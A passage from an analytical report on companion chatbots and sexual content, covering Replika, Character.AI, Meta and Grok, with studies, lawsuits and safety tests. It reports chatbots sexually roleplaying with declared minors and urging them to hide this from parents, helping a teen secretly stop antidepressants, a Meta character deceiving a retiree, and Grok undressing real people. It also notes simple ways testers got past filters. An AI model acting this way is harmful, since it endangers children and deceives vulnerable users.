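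In a later survey, 101 users recruited through Reddit rated Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. When asked how disappointed they would be, they gave Replika and their favourite app about the same score, 75. The different answers suggest that users meant more than annoyance by mourning. Kuyda helped the researchers post the second survey on the company's channels, so the respondents were probably more devoted than the average customer.

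To test cause and effect, the team ran experiments with users of various companion apps. In one, 320 people imagined an update. Half imagined that the companion stayed the same, and half that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Among people not given that option, coldness raised the average mourning score from 8 to 51 out of 100. Among those given it, the average after a cold update was 39.

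In another experiment, with 302 people, some imagined an update that made the companion better at understanding language. Others imagined one that let it talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the app had improved technically, but the second group mourned more (40 against 21). Participants were assigned to the scenarios at random, so the wording of the scenario caused the difference in mourning. But the scenarios were imaginary, and people often misjudge how they will feel about a loss.

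### Other updates and shutdowns

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in other apps. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended people's companions, and found enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of them, with 7.1 million posts and comments in total. For each event, they used a model to estimate what people would have written without the change, based on posts from the previous 90 days and from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They then measured how far the real posts differed from that estimate in the two weeks after the event.

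After a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by about 12%. These are relative changes, so if 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The increase in stress faded at a rate that would have erased it in about two weeks.

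Users reacted much more strongly when a company took away something that supported the relationship, such as a model, a feature or permission for romantic talk. The rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger after these removals than after other changes. Do and colleagues put Replika's removal in this group. They generally included an event only if users had already complained about it, so they mostly missed updates that people accepted quietly.

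Users of another companion app, Soulmate, lost the whole service when it closed in September 2023 after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around that time. Most described a complicated loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some held digital funerals.

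None of this research follows the same people over time. People who post in a companion forum are more involved than most users, and those in distress have more reason to post. Those who cancelled the app and felt better after a month probably stopped posting, as did those who became too unwell to write. The word counts and labels are based on what people wrote, not on clinical assessments. The longest period observed after a change was 30 days, so these studies can't show whether users settled down within weeks or suffered for months.

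### Harm from the removal, or dependence that was already there

One reading of the distress is that abruptly tightening the rules harms people. The users had done nothing wrong, many had paid for the feature, and some were relying on it. PC Gamer reported that users described their simulated sexual relationships as mental-health lifelines. In the coldness experiment, the change itself caused the mourning. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but leaves them exposed to what the company does. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* describes British research that fits this view. In a survey of 610 American adults who had used companion apps, those who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable.

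On the other reading, the distress shows that Luka had already made people dependent, and the removal only exposed it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural end to the relationship, and its vulnerability to the company closing the product, among the features that may make companions harmful. Protest is then poor evidence that users were better off before, since people also protest losing things that were bad for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's similar worry that GPT-4o, as a model tuned to people's emotions, may lead them to fight its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem.

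These readings are compatible. A company can make users dependent and then harm them further by suddenly taking away what they depend on. If that happened here, the loosening made the later tightening more painful. But the second reading needs more evidence than users' distress. People grieve when a friend moves away, and we don't usually conclude that the friendship was unhealthy. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on altered and lost companions, finds that the available evidence does not establish dependence on them as a clinical disorder. How much of the attachment Luka created is also unclear. Travis Butterworth told Tong that he turned to Replika out of loneliness and boredom after temporarily closing his business during the pandemic. People like him might have become attached to a chatbot that never mentioned sex.

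To tell whether the removal helped or harmed users, researchers would need to have measured their loneliness, human contact and reliance on the app before it and again a year later. If people who lost erotic roleplay ended up with more human company than similar people who kept it, this would support the view that the feature had been keeping them from other people. If they remained lonelier, they had probably lost real support. A company could test whether sexual features create dependence by offering them to a random half of its new adult users.

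Luka accidentally created something close to that test when it let only users who had joined before 1 February get erotic roleplay back. People who joined just before that date were probably similar to those who joined just after it, so researchers could have compared the two groups using Luka's records and a survey. However, few people in either group would have had time to form a deep attachment before the filters arrived.

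### Would notice, gradual change or an exemption have helped?

The case for giving users advance notice is reasonable but not strong. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people who were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly. The difference was greatest among the most attached participants. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but expressions of depression then grew by about 1.4% a day relative to events that companies had announced properly. ChatGPT's users, whom OpenAI had told about GPT-5 in advance, reacted less strongly than Replika's. But ChatGPT is a general assistant that fewer people treat as a partner, and that alone could explain the difference. Soulmate's users mourned even though they had a week to prepare.

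Practical help seems to matter more. Do and colleagues counted measures such as refunds, exported chats, continued access to an old model and links to mental-health support. When a company offered none of these, the immediate rise in the odds of a lonely post was 49% larger. The estimate depends on few events, so the plausible range is wide, from 7% to 108%. The analysis combines the measures, so it can't show which of them helped.

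I know of no direct test of phased removal, and it could make things worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who believed a change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship reported more closure. Similarly, a few days after Replika's filters appeared, users told Vice that some of the roleplay seemed to have returned, which added to the confusion. A phased removal with a published end date might avoid that problem, since users would know what they would lose and when.

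Exempting existing users is the option closest to what Luka eventually did. In the coldness experiment, being able to return to the old companion reduced mourning by about a quarter, but those participants still scored 39, compared with 16 for people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed. Luka's offer came seven weeks late, when users had already been through the loss. *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps*, from Links I Would Gchat You, reports that accusations of censorship continued after the reversal.

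Nobody measured whether the restoration made users feel better. The Reddit data in the 2024 study stop at the end of February, and the 30-day window of the published version ends in early March, about three weeks before Kuyda's announcement.

If Luka had exempted older accounts from the start, it would probably have spared many adults the shock. But any minors with those accounts would also have kept access to the sexual features, because Luka had never checked their ages.

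## Character.AI before the ban on minors, 2022 to 2025

Character.AI banned pornographic content from early on and kept its filter when users petitioned against it. Unlike Luka, it never sold sexual roleplay. Even so, by September 2025 at least six families had filed five lawsuits over harm to their children, all of which included complaints about sexual conversations.

### One model behind millions of characters

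Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. They had worked on LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google decided not to release, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against them and the company. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer attributed Google's caution to the risk of products that "can say anything". He said he wanted to build his own and "launch as fast as we can". The website opened in September 2022, and the phone apps followed in May 2023.

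To make a character, a user gives it a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The company's language model reads this definition together with the conversation so far and predicts what the character would say next, so the same model can play a *Star Wars* heroine, a homework tutor or a boyfriend. The user can also publish the character for others to use. Testers for ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) published one, and it went live at once, apparently without any safety review. Kentucky cites a count of more than 100 million characters by August 2025, while ParentsTogether Action gives 18 million. On either figure, staff could hardly have read every definition, so enforcing the rules fell mostly to the model's training and the filter.

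This design also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a character's replies. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that the law doesn't apply because the company controls the model, its training and its filters, so the chatbots' words are the company's own. That argument looks stronger for a homework tutor that turns romantic than for a character whose author wrote suggestive sample dialogue, although the company's model generates the replies in both cases.

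Character.AI was free to use. A subscription introduced in May 2023 cost $9.99 a month and offered benefits such as better memory, skipping the queue at busy times and early access to new features, but it did not unlock sexual content. The company therefore lacked Luka's direct commercial reason to make its chatbots more explicit. Kentucky alleges a more general motive, that the company put growth and engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

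### A weakly enforced ban

Character.AI never announced that sexual content was allowed, so there was no official first step that could start a slippery slope. The case is a test of what happens when a company bans sexual content but enforces the ban badly.

Character.AI's record can still help with one part of Volokh's inequality, the chance that the bad outcome happens even if the company refuses the first step. Children encountered sexual content on a service that prohibited it, so some of the exposure on looser services would probably have happened under a ban too. But a service that allows sexual content for adults may expose far more children than one that enforces a ban poorly, and Character.AI's record alone can't measure the difference.

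A slide would require later decisions to permit more, in addition to tolerance of violations. The known changes to Character.AI's rules from late 2024 tightened them, and the sexual scenes came from a model whose output the filter failed to block. Tolerating violations is still arguably a kind of loosening, since the site hosted openly romantic characters, including one called "Prince Ben (your boyfriend)", based on a Disney film series. Allowing romance but not sex is also the kind of middle position that Volokh expects to be hard to administer.

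The case is more awkward for people who think that refusing adult content is enough to protect children. Character.AI did refuse it.

### Thirteen-year-olds and declared birthdates

Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 and, until late 2025, relied on self-declared birthdates.

By 13 March 2025, people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. Kentucky took these figures from the company's records, but they are redacted in the complaint the state filed in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports them from a notice that cites the complaint. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed this notice in October 2026, after the company had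 sought bankruptcy protection.

About one account in ten therefore belonged to a declared minor. The number of children is less certain, since the total includes abandoned accounts and any duplicates, and the under-18 figure leaves out every minor who gave an adult birthdate. The attorneys general think this last group was probably significant. WKMS (2026) reported that Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, spoke of thousands of active users under 18 in his state alone.

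### What the families allege

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was the first wrongful-death lawsuit against the company. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. According to Futurism's summary, she claims that chatbots sexually and emotionally abused him, and that this led to obsessive use, mental suffering and his death. According to her complaint, his parents saw his mental health decline within a month or two of his first using the app. He withdrew to his bedroom, had problems at school and was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder.

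Kentucky's complaint reprints parts of the transcripts that Garcia filed. In them, chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones* hold highly sexual conversations with Setzer, and one encourages him to keep himself for it alone. He also told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and Kentucky says the chatbot echoed them. He wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with the character and could not go a day without it. According to the police report, he was talking to it just before he died.

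The transcripts are good evidence of what the product would say to a 14-year-old, but much weaker evidence of why he died. Lawyers selected them from a long history, and a teenager whose mental health is already failing may turn to a chatbot for that reason. The journal is stronger evidence because in it Setzer described distress at being apart from the character, a sign of emotional dependence. But it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the sexual scenes and how much from the constant affection.

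Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024 on behalf of children aged 11 and 17. The 17-year-old's family alleges that a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The 11-year-old's mother complained that her daughter had been exposed to sexualised content for two years. If so, the girl was about nine when it began, and the minimum age was 13.

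Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. One Colorado case concerns Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. Her parents' complaint includes sexual conversations with several characters, one of which described violent acts. She had told a chatbot that she planned to write a suicide letter. The television programme *60 Minutes* later reported that she had mentioned her intention to die 55 times and that the app had never alerted her parents or sought help. In the other two suits, parents say the chatbots drew their children into highly sexual exchanges.

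Character.AI introduced its separate model for teenagers only in December 2024. Setzer and Peralta had both died before then, so their cases are evidence about the original product and can't show whether the company's later changes worked.

### What the company answered and what the court decided

Character.AI said, "We care deeply about the safety of our users," in a statement quoted by Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site in its account of the Garcia case. Google has said that it played no part in developing the chatbots, but in 2024 it licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

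In court, the company relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In January 2025 the defendants asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and considers whether they would support a valid claim, so neither the company nor the judge was confirming them. According to Courthouse News, the company cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer argued that "the medium makes no difference".

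On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the case go ahead, including the claims over Google's alleged role. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage". Legal Newsline reported that she found the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She allowed Character.AI to argue on behalf of its users, who in her view have a right to receive the chatbots' output.

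Conway refused to grant First Amendment protection at an early stage and left the question open, so the headline of a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), goes too far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also holds that she got it wrong. The critics have a point about users' rights, since it is hard to see what right is at stake if nothing users receive is speech. But a finding that a chatbot's output is speech would not by itself have defeated every claim about how the company designed the product or let children use it.

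A company can always restrict what its own chatbots say, but if their output is protected speech, courts and legislatures have less power to make it do so.

Character.AI and Google settled the Garcia case in January 2026, according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a syndicated news report. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that they also agreed to settle several other families' lawsuits in early 2026. These cases ended before a court could decide whether a chatbot had caused a child's death or injury. Kentucky's lawsuit, filed in January 2026, was still active in October 2026.

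### The first tightening, December 2024 to March 2025

A few days after the Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate language model for users under 18 and promised parental controls, as Futurism's *Texas Attorney General Investigating Google-Backed AI Startup Accused of Inappropriate Interactions* describes. At about the same time, the Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into Character.AI and fourteen other companies. One of the laws he cited requires companies to give parents tools for managing a child's account. Character.AI may have planned these changes earlier, but it announced them under pressure from the families and the state.

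A separate, more cautious model wrote the replies to teenagers, so the same character could behave differently for a teenager and an adult. The company also put stricter filters on that model's inputs and outputs. This was a more careful design than the filters Luka had imposed on everyone in February 2023, because adults could keep their version.

Character.AI also began notifying users when they had spent an hour on the service, but they could continue after the notice. In March 2025 it added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the platform, which characters they had talked to most and how long they had spent with each. The email did not include the conversations, so a parent could see that a child had spent hours with one character without learning that the role-play was romantic. Teenagers had to turn the reports on themselves by entering a parent's email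 address, and ParentsTogether Action found that this option was not part of setting up an account.

The new protections all depended on the birthdate the user declared. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 25 still got the adult model and filter. Outside tests on accounts with a minor's birthdate therefore show how the protections worked under favourable conditions.

### The test that logged 669 harmful interactions

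The best-known of these tests appeared in September 2025. The published report names ParentsTogether Action, a nonprofit advocacy group, as the investigator and Heat Initiative, which campaigns on online safety, as its partner. ParentsTogether Action also presents the work as its own on its website, and the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report* credits both groups. One press report credited the test to the New York attorney general instead. The accounts were for invented children aged 12 to 15, though the Examiner gives their ages as 13 to 17.

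Adult testers invented five children and opened a new account for each. Four accounts gave the child's age. The fifth child, 12-year-old "Olivia", was too young to register, so her account listed her as 13, but she told every chatbot she was 12. The testers chose ten characters that might appeal to each child, including celebrities, film heroes and an art teacher. Each character had to have at least 5,000 previous interactions, so none were obscure.

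Testers first talked with each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, mentioning the child's age within the first five. They dropped characters that gave perfunctory or repetitive answers and kept the 26 that offered ideas and showed curiosity about the user. They talked with these for another 30 to 60 minutes, sometimes raising sensitive subjects and sometimes waiting to see whether the chatbot did. They reported about 50 hours of conversation and counted each reply with harmful content as one harmful interaction, regardless of its length.

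| Type of harm | Replies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

(The shares are rounded and add up to 101%.)

In the most serious conversations, characters with adult personas took part in simulated sexual acts with the invented children. Several told a child to hide the relationship from their parents. One character helped a 13-year-old plan to secretly stop taking her antidepressants. Others insisted they were human, complained of being abandoned or asked for more of the child's time. Full transcripts are available.

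The total of 669 harms is easy to misread because the categories are broad. "Grooming" includes simulated sex but also flirting, excessive praise, stroking a child's face, cuddling and carrying someone. All of these can be part of grooming when an adult does them to a child, and it is reasonable to object to them, but the 296 replies in this category are not all sexually explicit. Because harms are counted by reply, one long scene can also add dozens to the total, which therefore doesn't show how many separate incidents occurred.

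The rate of one harmful reply about every four and a half minutes is even less useful as an estimate of what ordinary teenagers encountered. The testers picked the livelier characters for longer sessions and sometimes steered the conversation towards risky subjects. Under the described schedule, one long session with each of the 26 characters would account for at most 38.5 hours of the testing, so the testers probably returned to some characters, which gives those characters more weight. The count also leaves out harmless replies, so readers can't calculate what fraction of the replies were harmful. The published method describes no check on whether two people would score the same reply alike. The Drexel researchers did make such a check for part of their sample of Replika reviews.

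Both groups wanted Character.AI restricted to adults, so they weren't neutral. They also dated Setzer's death to October 2024, confusing it with his mother's lawsuit. Neither point much weakens their main finding that, nine months after the company announced a model for teenagers, its chatbots were still playing out sexual scenes with users who had given a minor's age both at registration and in the chat.

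### Why the filters missed so much

The protections for teenagers blocked some harmful content. When a tester posing as "Emma", aged 13, typed a direct reference to self-harm, the service blocked the message and showed a helpline. The tester then made the same reference in common internet slang, and the character replied approvingly. The filters also blocked some slurs but not others. A homework tutor character refused to buy alcohol for "Amir", aged 14, but agreed to pose as a school friend so that his parents wouldn't worry.

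These results suggest that the filters handled recognisable words better than situations. Much of what makes an exchange grooming is spread over many messages. A compliment, a request for secrecy and a hug may each score low for sexual content, but they are alarming when one character is a 34-year-old teacher and the other is a 12-year-old child. A filter that scores each reply mainly on its wording will miss this context, and lowering its threshold would also block harmless affection. Character.AI hasn't disclosed how its filters weighed context, so this explanation is a guess.

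Removing individual characters doesn't solve the problem either. Character.AI took down chatbots imitating Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan that had featured in the test, and said that users had created them. That was sensible, but the model behind them remained available for new characters.

Other tests found similar problems but gave less detail. *AI Companions Decoded*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media with Stanford Brainstorm, a mental-health laboratory, reported that testers easily got round Character.AI's protections for teenagers. The accompanying assessment, which Kentucky quotes, found that protections were especially weak in voice calls, where teenagers could easily reach explicit sexual roleplay. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after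 she said she was a child, according to Nolan. The reporter was an adult, and if her account also said so, the test shows only that the chatbot ignored what she told it in conversation.

The unredacted complaint that Kentucky filed in October 2026 includes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots insulted users about their appearance or encouraged them to harm themselves. These conversations may come from ordinary use, but NDTV reports that their circumstances are unclear and that the filing doesn't give every user's age, though the state alleges that some were children. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, Character.AI received at least one direct warning within three months of announcing its new protections.

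None of this shows whether the teenage model was safer than the one it replaced. The new model could have halved the number of sexual replies and still produced everything that ParentsTogether Action recorded. Measuring the change would require comparing conversations on declared minors' accounts before and after December 2024, and only the company had those. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended chat.

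## Meta and xAI loosen their rules, 2025 to 2026

Character.AI's written rules always banned sexual content, so its history is weak evidence of what happens when a company decides to permit more. Meta and xAI both did so in products open to the public. Meta allowed romantic roleplay in the chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the owner of the social network X, gave its chatbot Grok a sexualised companion. Grok later became notorious for fake sexual images of real people. Those images need to be treated separately from erotic text roleplay with an invented character, which involves no third person, because they harm people who never used the product.

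### Meta's exemption for romantic roleplay

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta's chatbots had strict limits on racy conversation until 2023. That year, contestants at the hacker conference Defcon tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. This was much harder with Meta's chatbot than with its rivals', but Meta's was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta exempted romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors, and give minors access to chatbots that would play out sexual scenes.

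This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the decision, and a Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. But the newspaper also ran its own tests, holding hundreds of conversations from January 2025 with Meta AI, the company's assistant, and with characters that users had created. Meta AI took part in sexual scenarios with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused or changed the subject at first, but testers could regularly overcome this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. It also took part in sexual scenarios in the licensed voices of celebrities such as the wrestler and actor John Cena, although Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent this.

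Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, and its spokesman said the use they described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". That is a fair objection to any estimate of how many teenagers had such conversations, but it doesn't explain why the assistant would have them with a self-declared 13-year-old. A Meta employee had already written in an internal note that the assistant would break its rules within a few prompts, even after a user said they were 13.

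Meta still tightened its rules for teenagers. Zuckerberg had at first vetoed a proposal to limit companionship chatbots to older teenagers, but in late 2024 he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from characters created by users. At about the time of the Journal's April 2025 story, 404 Media reported that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio, the platform for these characters. Meta also gave teen accounts a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing. In tests shortly before the Journal's story was published, Meta AI still often took part in roleplay with users who said they were underage, probably because the new version depended on the registered age. Adults could still engage in romantic roleplay, including with characters described as high-school students.

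### The guidelines on "romantic or sensual" chat

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The document permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reproduces the Reuters report.

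The guidelines make the April findings look worse, because a model trained to follow such a rule can learn to flirt with children. But the sexual scenes in the Journal's tests went beyond "romantic or sensual". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said company policy prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, and admitted that enforcement was inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that Meta had a permissive rule and enforced the remaining limits poorly.

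Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", but the company would not release the revised version. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Markey found it inexplicable that the rule had ever existed and noted that the document repeatedly gave examples involving children. Several departments had approved the text, so it is hard to believe that the passages were a mistake. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps while it built a new version, though teenagers could still use Meta AI.

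Meta's history supports the prediction about minors better than the other three. Staff predicted the exposure, and the Defcon result gives some idea of how the chatbots behaved earlier. That idea is rough because the contest didn't test romantic chat on teenagers' accounts, and Meta has published no figures on how often such conversations took place.

The prediction about worse content is harder to judge, because Reuters did not report when Meta adopted the passage permitting romantic chat with children. Meta may have added it after exempting adult romance, which would fit the prediction, or as part of the same loosening. The same document allowed chatbots to produce demeaning statements about racial groups, and false claims if they carried a disclaimer. This could fit the prediction that other safety rules would weaken, but Zuckerberg was already complaining about strict guardrails in general.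 Meta could have loosened all of these rules because of his impatience, without one change leading to another.

None of this reporting measured emotional dependence. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* recounts a death that Reuters reported on the same day as the guidelines story. A flirtatious Meta character convinced a retiree that it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York, and he died after a fall on his way there. This was a grave harm, but its immediate cause seems to have been deception about what he was talking to.

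### Grok's companions

xAI launched its companions in July 2025. The best known was Ani, an anime-style young woman in a corset, and Euronews (2025) reported that she had a "Not Safe for Work" mode. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* described her as possessive and said that the companions were for subscribers to SuperGrok, the paid version. A press report reposted by Inbox.lv found that users could reach her even with the app in "kids mode".

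Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 using accounts for ages 13 to 17. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the website did not ask for an age and that the app accepted any birthdate. A teenager who gave a real birthdate was supposed to get only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the adult companions' voices and with explicit sexual content. This is more serious than a teenager lying about their age, because here the teenager has done what the app asked.

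The assessment also described features likely to encourage dependence. Users unlocked clothing for a companion by keeping up a "streak" of regular use, and notifications invited them back into sexual scenes. Companions claimed to be more understanding than the user's real friends. These features make the prediction about dependence plausible, but the testers did not measure whether anyone became dependent. They also did not separate the effect of sexual content from that of the rewards, which a company could offer with a nonsexual companion.

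The testers also found that companions often responded to mentions of self-harm by reassuring the user about the relationship instead of directing them to help. Without a similar test from before July 2025, we cannot tell whether Grok had got worse. xAI had long advertised it as willing to answer "almost any question", so its handling of self-harm may have been poor from the start. xAI still offered the erotic companions in January 2026, so it had not reversed its policy as Meta had.

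### The images of real people

Grok also has a public account on X. Anyone can tag it in a reply and ask it to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy" mode. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites this mode as a sign that the company was deliberately seeking edgier content. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any image on X, according to an AFP report carried by Antena 3, *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*.

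On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Users asked it to undress women and children in images, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Three groups estimated how much of the output was sexual.

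| Analysis | Images examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times | 525,000 posted 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |
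| AI Forensics | About 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

The first two totals are compatible because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted men and children and covered two more days. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* notes that the Center also used AI to help classify its sample. The Center counted images of anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear, so many of its 3 million images were not explicit.

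The figure for children is the least certain. The sample contained only 101 such images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error.

Neither total is limited to people who had not consented. In a separate analysis of about 500 posts, reported by the Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of what users were doing was abuse of real people.

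### What X restricted

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) objected that this seemed to treat nonconsensual sexual images as a premium service. A week after introducing the limit, X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked some functions in countries where the content was illegal, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*.

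The restrictions partly worked. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its wider ban at about the same time, so it had probably already applied some safeguards, though the paywall and fading interest may also have contributed to the drop. Common Sense Media could still get revealing fakes of real people with a free account. Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions did not cover, would produce full nudity and sexual acts.

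X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. The companies did not answer The New York Times's questions. According to Common Sense Media, they blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking". The hacking excuse is weak, because many users typed their requests in plain English. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship.

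### Adult content or missing safeguards

Grok was undressing real people before xAI released Ani, its erotic companion, in July 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. Allowing erotic companionship therefore can't have started the abuse, as a supporter of the slippery-slope argument might infer from the sequence of Ani, a "spicy" mode and then millions of sexualised images. It may, however, have reinforced a culture in which nobody stopped the abuse.

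Many of the images would also have been allowed under a ban on pornography. A bikini picture made by a stranger from a woman's graduation photograph is abusive, even though the same picture would be ordinary content if she had posted it herself. Grok needed a rule about real people and consent. A company can set that rule separately from its rules on sexual content, as Meta did in guidelines that allowed romantic chat with children but required staff to reject requests for images of Taylor Swift naked.

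Allowing adult content probably made the abuse more severe. The most explicit fakes came from the app and website, where Grok would generate nudity, and a model that refused all nudity could not easily have produced them. But I think missing safeguards explain most of what happened on X. The missing safeguards and the decision to allow adult content may both come from the same attitude at the company. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value", and cites a report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The case is therefore a serious warning about careless companies, but only weak evidence that erotic text leads to image abuse.

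### The investigations at the end of 2026

The British regulator Ofcom opened its case against X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Ofcom had also found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X could still respond to provisional findings before any final decision.

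The standalone Grok service produced the worst images, but Ofcom has said it could not investigate illegal images made there because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

The European Commission was still investigating in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The ban does not prohibit erotic conversation between an adult and a chatbot.

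## OpenAI's plan for adult content, 2024 to 2026

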